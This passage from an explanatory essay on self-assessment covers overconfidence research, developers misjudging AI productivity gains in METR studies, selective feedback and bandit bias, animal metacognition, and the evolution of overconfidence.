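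Low scorers do overrate themselves, whatever the cause. A teacher who let the simulated students decide who needed extra lessons would miss most of those who needed them. The critics have undermined the use of the percentile figures as evidence that low skill causes poor self-judgement. The training experiment is better evidence because students were assigned to the lesson at random, so regression to the mean would affect both groups alike. Together with the 2021 study, it suggests that the dual burden is real for skills like grammar and logic but explains much less of the gap than the original figures seemed to show.

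### Three kinds of overconfidence

On the logical reasoning test, students estimated on average that they had got 13.3 questions right, close to the true 12.9, but they overestimated their rank, placing themselves at the 61st percentile. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Don Moore and Paul Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers had often treated as one. *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking that one did better than others. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate.

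Task difficulty pushes overestimation and overplacement in opposite directions. Moore and Healy's explanation is that after a test, people have some idea how they did and less idea how others did, so they fill the gaps with what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects to score 6 on a typical ten-question quiz. The table shows what happens when a quiz turns out to be unusually hard or easy and everyone gets the same score.

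| Quiz | Everyone's actual score | Student's estimate of own score | Student's estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 7 |

On the hard quiz, the student overestimates her score but thinks she did worse than the others. On the easy quiz, she underestimates her score but thinks she did better than the others. She can make both mistakes without being vain, because her estimate of her own score moves two thirds of the way from 6 to the true score, while her estimate of the others' scores moves only one third of the way.

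People tend to place themselves above average on things most people find easy and below average on things most people find hard, so the better-than-average effect is not universal. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) note that traits such as honesty and attractiveness often have no objective measure to compare self-ratings with.

Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking for a range, such as two dates between which someone is 90% sure an event happened. In many experiments, these ranges contain the right answer only about half the time. Overprecision doesn't reverse on easy tasks the way overplacement does on hard ones. When people instead give a confidence for each answer, as Ada and Ben did, subtracting their success rate from their average confidence cannot separate overprecision from overestimation.

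### Seeing bias in others

Knowing about these errors does not necessarily help people notice their own. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described common biases to people and asked how much each applied to themselves and to others. People rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates and other travellers at an airport.

In a follow-up study, most students who had rated themselves above average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading about the better-than-average effect. In another study, students took a test and judged how good a measure it was. Those who scored low and dismissed the test saw no bias in their own judgment, but they did see it when a classmate with a low score did the same. Part of the reason is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts, and many biases can't be detected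 that way.

The comparison with others does not show who is biased, because any one person who claims to be less biased than average may be right, even though the group as a whole must be wrong. The follow-up study is more informative because it started from people's own ratings, though some of the students in it may really have been above average.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

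People can also misjudge how a tool affects their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each one.

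Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine learning experts, who also had no measurements but were judging other people's work, were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers reported how long each task took, so they had the information needed to detect the slowdown. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who finished a task with AI could only guess how long it would have taken without it. The random assignment made a fair comparison possible. Because there were so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The result applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with tools from early 2025.

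METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. It considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment left out many of the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

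Those beliefs may still contain useful information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the second experiment and estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If that difference is real, programmers can partly tell where AI helps even when they misjudge how much it helps.

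In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up the same program. Each used one of two AI models, chosen at random, so no one had to work without AI. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This comparison measures the gain from a better model and provides little evidence about the gain over having no AI.

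Surveys give higher figures, but they have no measurement to check them against. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work, in a survey run between February and April 2026. The median answer for speed was a factor of 3, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

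METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favours the view that this made them more realistic. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with the work they do.

Using AI can also distort people's estimates of their test scores. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes, Steeven Villa and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use AI to answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. The usual difference in self-assessment between low and high scorers disappeared, and people who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. The comparison population was not randomly assigned to work without AI, so the study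 does not show how much of the overestimation AI caused. Kruger and Dunning's students, who took a similar 20-question test without AI, overestimated their scores by less than half a point on average.

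## Why does experience often fail to correct a wrong self-assessment?

People can make the same kind of judgement for years without learning how good their judgements are. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, noted that experts and laypeople alike were very confident in judgements that research had found to be poor. They pointed out that people often judge in order to act, and later use the outcome to decide whether the judgement was right. A bank, for example, sees whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so it can't check whether its refusals were right. This is called *selective feedback*, because the learner's own choices determine which outcomes it sees.

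### A recruiter with no skill

Suppose a recruiter believes she can spot talent, but her choices are no better than chance. She hires 100 of 1,000 applicants, 700 of whom would do the job well. About 70 of her hires will do well, as would about 630 of the 900 applicants she rejected.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hired | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 900 rejected | 630 | 270 | 70% |

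The recruiter sees only the first row, where 70 of her 100 hires do well, so she concludes that her method works. She would need the second row to discover that it doesn't. Her success rate mostly reflects how good the applicants were. If only 30% of the applicants in a pool would succeed, a skilled recruiter whose hires succeeded 50% of the time would still have a worse record than hers.

More experience of the same kind doesn't help. After ten years, a manager who has hired 1,000 people, about 700 of them successfully, knows her success rate precisely. She still knows nothing about her skill at choosing, because she hasn't seen how the people she turned away would have done. Her confidence has probably grown, because in Einhorn and Hogarth's model it depends on how often people get positive and negative feedback and how important that feedback is. They also describe how hard people find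 it to look for evidence against their own beliefs. To find it here, she would have to track down the people she rejected.

Her decision can also change the outcome. If good company training raises the new staff's success rate to 80%, she may credit the extra ten successes to her own judgement. Following up the rejected applicants could then mislead her too, because they never had the training.

### The hot stove effect

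Selective feedback can also preserve beliefs that are too pessimistic. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

1. A learner tries an option a few times and, by luck, gets results that are better or worse than usual.
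2. If they were better, the learner chooses the option again, and further results pull the estimate down towards the truth.
3. If they were worse, the learner goes elsewhere. No further results arrive, and the estimate stays too low.

For example, suppose a diner's usual restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a new one does so 60% of the time. The diner keeps going to the new restaurant until fewer than half of its meals have been good, then goes back to the old one for ever. 40% of diners leave after a bad first meal, and others leave later, after an unlucky run. The probability of leaving at some point is 0.4/0.6, so two diners in three give up the better restaurant, believing it is worse. If the new restaurant served good meals only 40% of the time, every diner would eventually find out that it was worse.

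Wrong beliefs about oneself can persist in the same way. A pupil who does badly on two early maths tests and drops the subject will never learn that those results were unlucky, while one who overrates their ability and continues will have more results to learn from. Denrell and March suggest that this process may explain some of the caution and resistance to change that people usually attribute to character.

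A learner can come to underrate an option without abandoning it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes two samples of an option whose true value is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise just one more. A first average of +1 then shrinks to about 0.17 on average, because the ten new results outweigh the first two, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an estimate that is too low.

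Those learners treat every result equally, whereas a more sophisticated learner would trust small samples less. Denrell shows that learners who make this adjustment perfectly, using Bayes' rule, have no bias on average. But if values and results follow bell curves, more than half of these learners still end up believing that their option is worse than the average option, while a minority with higher estimates keeps the average unbiased.

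### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this with a computer game called BeanFest. Their 88 students saw 36 beans of different shapes and speckle patterns, three times each. Eating a bean either added or removed ten units of energy, and players learned which only if they ate it. In a later test, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans and 61% of the good ones.

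One possible explanation is that bad experiences are more memorable. A second experiment tested this by showing half the players what each refused bean would have done. The gap disappeared for them but remained for players who saw only the effects of the beans they chose. Players' mistakes had mostly been to take good beans for bad. Full feedback evened out the two kinds of mistake but didn't make players more accurate overall.

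In another experiment, players received a tip, supposedly from a successful earlier player, that a certain kind of bean was good or bad. Players who had heard that a bad bean was good tried it, and by the fourth encounter they avoided it as often as players who had received a correct warning. Players who had heard that a good bean was bad mostly kept avoiding it and did much worse on it in the final test.

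A simple neural network made the same mistakes as people when it learned only from beans it rated highly enough to "eat" (Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, 2003, *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*). It identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. When it learned from every bean, it made no errors. Selective feedback can therefore produce this gap without any fear of bad beans. People did show some additional pessimism, since even with full feedback they tended to classify an unfamiliar bean as bad when it looked equally similar to known good and bad ones.

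### Records with missing outcomes

Computer programs that learn from past decisions have no data on outcomes that those decisions kept anyone from observing. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. A program trained or tested on court records therefore has outcomes only for people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

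A lending program can overestimate how often applicants will repay if it learns only from approved loans. Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply. Loan officers interview them and approve the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 190 repay. Of the other 800, only 600 would have repaid. A program that has data on their incomes but not their interviews will learn that people with irregular incomes repay 95% of the time, when the true figure for all 1,000 is 79%. Testing it on more past loans won't reveal the error, because the same officers chose those borrowers too.

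Judges also get selective feedback on their own decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. Selective feedback may be one reason they hadn't noticed, though the study doesn't test this. The problem also affects newer AI systems that advise or replace human decision-makers. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating such a system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

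Programs that choose what to try next have the hot stove problem. Suppose treatments A and B each cure half of all patients. A program gives each treatment to one patient, then gives a third patient whichever worked better, or A if they tie. The four possible results of the first two trials are equally likely.

| First two patients | Third patient gets | Average cure rate recorded for A | Average cure rate recorded for B |
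|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cured | A | 25% | 0% |
| Only A's patient cured | A | 75% | 0% |
| Only B's patient cured | B | 0% | 75% |
| Both cured | A | 75% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **43.75%** | **43.75%** |

Both treatments look worse than they are, although every record is accurate. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work out the size of the error for any pair of cure rates. If A cures a share $\mu_A$ of patients and B a share $\mu_B$, the average error for A is

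$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B.$$

The factor $\mu_B$ appears because A's first result matters only if B's patient was cured; otherwise A gets the third patient anyway. Nie and colleagues prove that, under many common methods of choosing what to try next, the estimate of an option can be too low on average but never too high on average, provided the analyst fixes the option and the number of trials in advance.

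Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that this condition matters. Someone who stops when the results look good gets the opposite error, an overestimate. For example, if a student who solves a certain kind of problem half the time practises until the first success and then stops, their recorded success rate will average 69%. Reporting only the option with the best record also produces an overestimate, which is the optimizer's curse again. So a learner can underrate the options it gave up and overrate the one it settled on.

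### Exploration and what it costs

*Exploration* means choosing an option that currently looks worse to learn more about it. Suppose the diner picks a restaurant at random on one visit in ten. Once the diner knows which restaurant is better, half of those random visits are still to that one, so a diner who explores misses about one good meal in 200, compared with one in ten for a diner who has wrongly given up the better restaurant.

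Some methods explore more selectively, such as an *upper confidence bound* algorithm, which adds a bonus to each option's estimate and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options it has tried less often. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, an algorithm of this type soon stopped underestimating the best option. An algorithm that always picked the option with the highest average did not, because it sometimes got stuck on a worse one. Both algorithms could go on underestimating the worse options for a long time. This hardly affects which option they pick, but if the options were medical treatments, it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know how well each one works.

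The recruiter could test her judgement by hiring some applicants at random. If she has no skill, this should cause no extra failures, because her usual choices are no better than random. If her judgement raises the success rate from 70% to 85%, 100 random hires will include about 15 extra failures. Comparing them with 400 of her own choices would measure her advantage with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 15.

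Exploration had a drawback in BeanFest too. In one experiment, the researchers encouraged some players to focus on gains and others on avoiding losses. The gain-focused players chose 69% of the beans they met, compared with 56% for the others, and their test accuracy differed less between good and bad beans. But they also chose more of the bad beans (61%, compared with 46%), and their overall accuracy was no better.

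Courts can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to see what happens. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, a method they call *contraction*. Suppose one judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them fail to return. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 800 of 1,000, and 150 fail to return. An algorithm then picks out the 100 of the lenient judge's 900 that it rates riskiest. If 60 of those 100 failed to return, 120 failures remain among the other 800, which is 30 fewer than under the stricter judge. Every outcome in this comparison is known. The method works only if the two judges get similar cases, and it can't show how the algorithm would handle defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

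### Where experience does teach

Weather forecasters get feedback without having to explore. Their forecasts don't affect the weather, and they find out the next day whether it rained, whatever they predicted. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined about 25,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years in the 1970s. When forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained close to 20% of the time, and the match was similarly good at higher probabilities.

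Doctors greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. Nine doctors estimated this probability for 1,531 patients with a cough, and the researchers compared the estimates with chest X-rays. When the doctors put the probability above 80%, only about 20% of the patients had pneumonia.

Feedback is a plausible reason for the difference. A doctor who sends a patient home with cough medicine may never hear how the illness turned out, and a patient who recovers on antibiotics may not have had pneumonia. But forecasters and doctors also differ in other ways. Forecasters state probabilities every day, while doctors rarely put a number on a diagnosis. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so doctors may lean towards high estimates of its probability.

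Hogarth later called the two kinds of setting *kind* and *wicked*. A kind environment provides accurate and reliable feedback, while in a wicked one feedback is missing or biased (Learning Spy, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). Meteorology is his example of a kind environment. One of his wicked examples is a doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected many of them with the disease he had predicted.

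Even prompt and honest feedback isn't always enough to correct a wrong self-assessment. In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other experts, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Events must follow patterns regular enough to make them at least partly predictable, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those patterns. Chess meets both conditions, but picking stocks fails the first, so decades of daily results teach stock pickers very little.

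Kahneman experienced this himself as a young psychologist choosing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. According to Clean Language's *The illusion of validity*, his team regularly heard how their candidates had done, and learned that their ability to predict performance was "negligible". By Kahneman's account, they still felt sure about each new candidate. He and Klein concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold, and that anyone deciding whether to trust an intuition should look at the environment and the expert's history of learning in it.

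## How do animals monitor their own actions, and what does natural selection correct?

Animals can't report how confident they are, so researchers let them avoid a test and record when the animals do so. An animal that mostly avoids the tests it would have failed has some information about its own accuracy.

Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* describes a 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw an image and had to remember it through a delay. On some trials it could then choose to take a memory test, which earned a favourite food for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, or decline and receive a less attractive food for certain. On other trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on compulsory ones. They declined more often after long delays, and nearly always when the experimenter had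 shown no image.

Earlier experiments had simpler explanations. In 1995, a dolphin had to distinguish a 2,100-hertz tone from lower ones, and it could press a third paddle to skip a trial. It mostly skipped tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest. But it may have learned that those tones rarely led to food, or used its own hesitation as a cue. Neither explanation fits Hampton's monkeys well, because they saw new images every day and chose before the test appeared.

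According to Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, another simple explanation does fit. In a model that David Smith and colleagues published in 2008, each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. Declining the test always earns food, so its strength is constant. The strength of taking the test depends on how well the memory has survived.

Suppose a test offers four images, and a monkey's memory is strong on half the trials and gone on the other half. It gets 90% right with a strong memory and 25% by guessing, so it scores 57.5% on tests it can't decline. If only a strong memory leads it to choose the test over the certain food, it will score 90% on the tests it chooses. Longer delays erase more memories, so it will also decline more often after them.

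Crystal reports that this model reproduces Hampton's results, including the trials with no image, and that a model based on associative learning does too. Crystal had published similar results in rats as evidence of metacognition, but now considers such evidence insufficient. Smith's group disagrees, although it built the first model. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argue that associative mechanisms explain some of the field's important results poorly.

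The dispute is about how the monkeys do this. On either account, their choices separate tests they will probably pass from tests they will probably fail, which is discrimination in the statistical sense. But the same memory guides the decision to take the test and supplies the answer, so a monkey with a strong memory of the wrong image would take the test and fail it.

### How long a rat will wait

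In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort smells into two categories. Smells near the boundary were harder to sort. In one version, the reward for a right answer came after a long delay, and a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial. Kepecs compared this to a driver looking for a restaurant, who will turn back sooner if unsure of the route (Medical Xpress, 2008).

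Rats waited longer when the evidence for their choice was better. *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010) points out that they also gave up more often after wrong choices, before any feedback showed they were wrong.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a rat perceives each smell with a random error with standard deviation 1. It picks the category on the side of the boundary where it perceives the smell, and its confidence is the perceived distance from the boundary. An easy smell lies 1 unit from the boundary and a hard one 0.25 units.

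| | Easy smell | Hard smell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that are right | 84% | 60% |
| Average confidence when right | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The rat makes a mistake only if the random error pushes the perceived smell across the boundary, usually to just past it. The rat therefore has low confidence in its wrong choices, especially for easy smells. A rat that had only learned which smells tend to bring little reward would be equally confident in its right and wrong choices about the same smell.

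Kepecs and colleagues found that many neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, fired at rates that matched models of this kind. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* reports that inactivating the area disrupted rats' waiting without making their choices less accurate. The brain can therefore lose some of its ability to evaluate a choice and still choose equally well.

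This method detects errors that come from random noise. A rat that had learned the wrong boundary could be confidently wrong about smells between that boundary and the correct one. It would wait for rewards, and only their absence could correct it.

### How a songbird hears its own mistakes

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, then practises until he can reproduce it. He gets no food for a good attempt. *Correctness is its own reward* describes this as reinforcement learning in which the bird must build its own reward function, using the memorised song as a standard.

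A bird can use the standard only if he can hear himself. In 1965, Masakazu Konishi reported that white-crowned sparrows sang abnormally if he deafened them after they had heard adult song but before they had practised it. Adult zebra finches also need their hearing to maintain their songs. After deafening, the songs of young adults deteriorate within weeks, while those of older birds can take a year or more.

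In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues looked for the error signal in the brains of zebra finches. While the birds sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one syllable in slightly under half of the songs, so that the birds seemed to hear themselves make a mistake. The researchers recorded 125 neurons in a region that supplies the brain's song-learning circuit with dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards. They confirmed that 14 of these neurons were connected to the circuit, and 13 of those 14 responded to the apparent errors.

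After a distorted syllable, the responding neurons reduced their firing by 75% on average, starting about 58 milliseconds after the distortion began. When the syllable came out undistorted, they fired 77% faster than usual. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67% when the first syllable came out undistorted, but by only 22% when the second did. The neurons' firing therefore depended on how well that syllable had recently gone, as well as on how closely the attempt matched the song the bird was aiming for.

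The same neurons did not respond differently to distorted and normal recordings of the bird's song when he was not singing, so they were not just responding to an unpleasant noise. When the computer distorted only low-pitched or only high-pitched versions of a syllable, the false feedback made birds shift their pitch to avoid the distortion, even though they had sung those versions correctly.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in six young finches while they learned normally, without distortion. For 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after attempts closer to the bird's eventual adult version than his recent ones. For all 25, it fell after attempts further away. Dopamine also predicted how a syllable would change over the next few hundred attempts. This is evidence that the signal guides learning,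 although the researchers did not manipulate dopamine in these birds.

The standard can also be wrong for the species. Makoto Araki and colleagues reported in 2016 that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with zebra finch timing. Practice made these birds better at singing the wrong syllables. They kept the timing of their own species because part of the standard is inborn.

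### Selection as a judge of the evaluator

A bird gets its memorised song from another bird, but animals inherit many of the standards they use to judge their actions, such as finding sugar pleasant and injury painful. They need these inherited standards because they can't perceive their own reproductive success while they act. *Learning and evolution* explains that an animal's senses indicate only very indirectly how well it is doing, and that evolution may turn this information into signals the animal can learn from.

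A simulation in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) shows how this could happen. Its creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each had two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* rated the creature's current situation as good or bad, and the *action network* chose its next move.

1. A creature inherits its evaluation network, which stays the same for life, and the starting state of its action network.
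2. At each step, the evaluation network rates the new situation.
3. If the rating has risen since the last step, the action network learns to repeat the move in similar situations. If it has fallen, the action network learns to do something else.
4. Creatures that gather enough energy reproduce, with random mutations. Their offspring inherit the original networks and nothing that the parent learned.

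The environment gave no reward, so a creature whose evaluation network rated being near predators highly would learn to approach them and, by its own ratings, would keep improving. The error could disappear only when such creatures died without offspring. Populations with both evolution and learning tended to survive longer than populations with only one. In one long-lived population, creatures at first inherited a liking for plants and learned to approach them, while later generations were born approaching them.

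If selection scores evaluators by reproductive success, one might expect the best evaluator to reward exactly that. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found otherwise. They define the best reward function for a learner as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big],$$

where $E$ is an environment, $h_{r,E}$ is the learner's whole life in it with reward function $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that life. The learner never sees $F$. It learns from $r$.

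In one experiment, a learner spent 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but the learner could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one gave these rewards.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
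| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by a further 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. When the penalty was too large, the learner spent so much time drinking that it didn't eat enough.

In another experiment, learners had to open boxes to get food, but no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of their lives. The best reward function made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Learners with that function opened boxes from the start, which an observer might have called play, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Those rewarded only for eating still had to learn how to open the boxes.

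Thirst and box-opening are proxies for fitness. They help by giving a learner with a short life quick feedback about things that benefit it later. Singh and colleagues found them by trying every reward function on a list, so the experiments show which functions selection would favour, but not that evolution would find them. The best function also depended on the environments tested, so if water no longer affected fitness, the penalty for thirst would only waste the learner's time.

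### When the environment changes

Biologists call the natural version of this problem an *evolutionary trap*. A cue that once led animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones because the environment has changed faster than their preferences.

In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported seeing male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with brown beer bottles. The bottles' colour and bumpy glass resemble a female's wing cases, so they fit the males' inherited standard for a mate very well. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted males. Six males mounted the bottles in all. They did not leave unless someone removed them, and one stayed while ants attacked it.

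Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light reflected from its surface. In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics investigated why mayflies in Hungary were laying eggs on a dry asphalt road near a stream. The asphalt polarised light more strongly than the water did. In their tests, shiny black plastic attracted the mayflies, but shiny white plastic and aluminium foil did not. Eggs laid on a road die, but the mother never finds out, so her experience can't correct the mistake.

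Natural selection can correct mayflies' preference for asphalt if some mayflies inherit a different preference. Suppose one mayfly in 1,000 avoids asphalt, all offspring inherit their parent's preference, and the other mayflies lose a fixed share of their offspring to the road. The number of generations before half the population avoids asphalt depends on that share.

| Offspring lost to the road | Generations until half avoid it |
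|---|---|
| 1% | 687 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 50% | 10 |

Heavy losses speed up the correction but may destroy the population before it is complete. If mayflies that avoid asphalt just replace themselves, and the others lose half their offspring, a population of one million will shrink to about 2,000 in those ten generations. If none of the million had avoided asphalt, there would have been no avoidance for selection to favour.

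Some animals do adapt quickly. People brought poisonous cane toads to Australia in 1935, and many snakes that ate them died. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported in 2006 that black snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them, and more resistant to their poison, than black snakes from toad-free areas. The researchers could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toads, so learning probably doesn't explain the difference. The change took fewer than 23 generations.

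Fast adaptation can also trap a population. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) followed butterflies in a Nevada meadow that had evolved to lay their eggs on plantain, a weed spread partly by cattle ranching. Their caterpillars survived better on it than on the native plant. Then ranching stopped, tall grass shaded the plantain, and the caterpillars became too cold to thrive. The population died out within a few years, although the native plant was still there. In each generation, selection had favoured the plant that worked best at the time, and it could not adjust for a change in ranching that had not yet happened.

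### Why selection may favour wrong beliefs

Natural selection provides outside feedback, because whether an animal leaves offspring doesn't depend on what the animal believes. But this feedback contains far less information than the right answer for each decision would. A life produces one result, the number of surviving offspring, which reflects thousands of decisions and a great deal of luck. In a population of 50, an inherited error that reduces an animal's offspring by 1% will spread or disappear mostly by chance.

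Natural selection also favours accuracy only where it helps an animal reproduce. Suppose that fleeing from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to flee from a predator does as much harm as losing 100. The animal should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. Even if it judges that chance perfectly, nearly all its flights may be unnecessary, so frequent false alarms don't prove that it has a false belief.

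Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, argue that selection can favour false beliefs about oneself. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth $r$. If only one claims it, that individual gets it for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost $c$, and the stronger one gets the resource. Average fitness is therefore

$$E(f) = p_W(r-c) - p_L\,c + p_O\,r,$$

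where $p_W$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities of winning and losing a fight, and $p_O$ is the probability of getting the resource unopposed.

Each individual claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger. It perceives its rival's strength with a random error, and its own as the true value plus a bias $k$. A positive $k$ is overconfidence, meaning that the individual overestimates its own ability. In the simplest version, the error about the rival is always the same size and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The bias that evolves then depends on the ratio of benefit to cost.

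| Benefit divided by cost | Populations that can persist |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or everyone is unbiased if errors about rivals are small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident, or, with moderate errors about rivals, a mixture of very underconfident and unbiased individuals |

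In a more realistic version, where the errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence evolves when the ratio is above about 0.7 and underconfidence when it is below. Unbiased individuals do best only when the ratio is exactly at this threshold. Larger errors about rivals favour a stronger bias.

A rough calculation shows why an individual that is as likely to win a fight as to lose it can still gain by claiming. If its rival claims half the time, regardless of who is stronger, claiming brings $r$ when the rival stays away and an average of $r/2 - c$ when it doesn't, or $\tfrac{3}{4}r - \tfrac{1}{2}c$ overall. This is positive if $r/c$ is above 2/3, close to the threshold of 0.7. Individuals that claim only when they seem stronger miss some of these opportunities, and overconfidence makes them claim more often.

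But changing the rule would work just as well. An individual with bias $k$ claims the resource when

$$\theta_i + k > \theta_j + v,$$

where $\theta_i$ is its own strength, $\theta_j$ its rival's and $v$ the error. Moving $k$ to the other side gives the rule of an individual that sees its own strength accurately and makes a claim unless its rival seems stronger by $k$ or more. The two behave identically in every contest, so selection can't favour one over the other. James Marshall and colleagues raised a related objection in 2013. They distinguished biased beliefs from biased behaviour and argued that explanations of this kind had not shown why selection would produce the beliefs.

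Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their overconfident individuals act as if they were weighing up risks correctly. They reply that a fixed bias may take fewer resources, work faster or be easier for evolution to reach than accurate beliefs that produce the same behaviour. This claim about brains is plausible, but their model does not test it. A fixed bias is also less flexible. When fights become more dangerous, an animal with accurate beliefs can become more cautious, while one with a fixed bias will keep overrating itself. Johnson and Fowler suggest that human overconfidence may now do harm in settings such as war, where the losses from conflict are larger relative to the possible gains.

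To apply the model to people, we would need to know how much contested resources were worth to our ancestors and how much harm came from fighting for them, and nobody has measured either. The model also treats overconfidence as a general human trait. But Moore and Healy found that people often underestimate their scores on easy tests and place themselves below average at things most people find hard. A single inherited bias towards overrating oneself would not produce that pattern.

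## Does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

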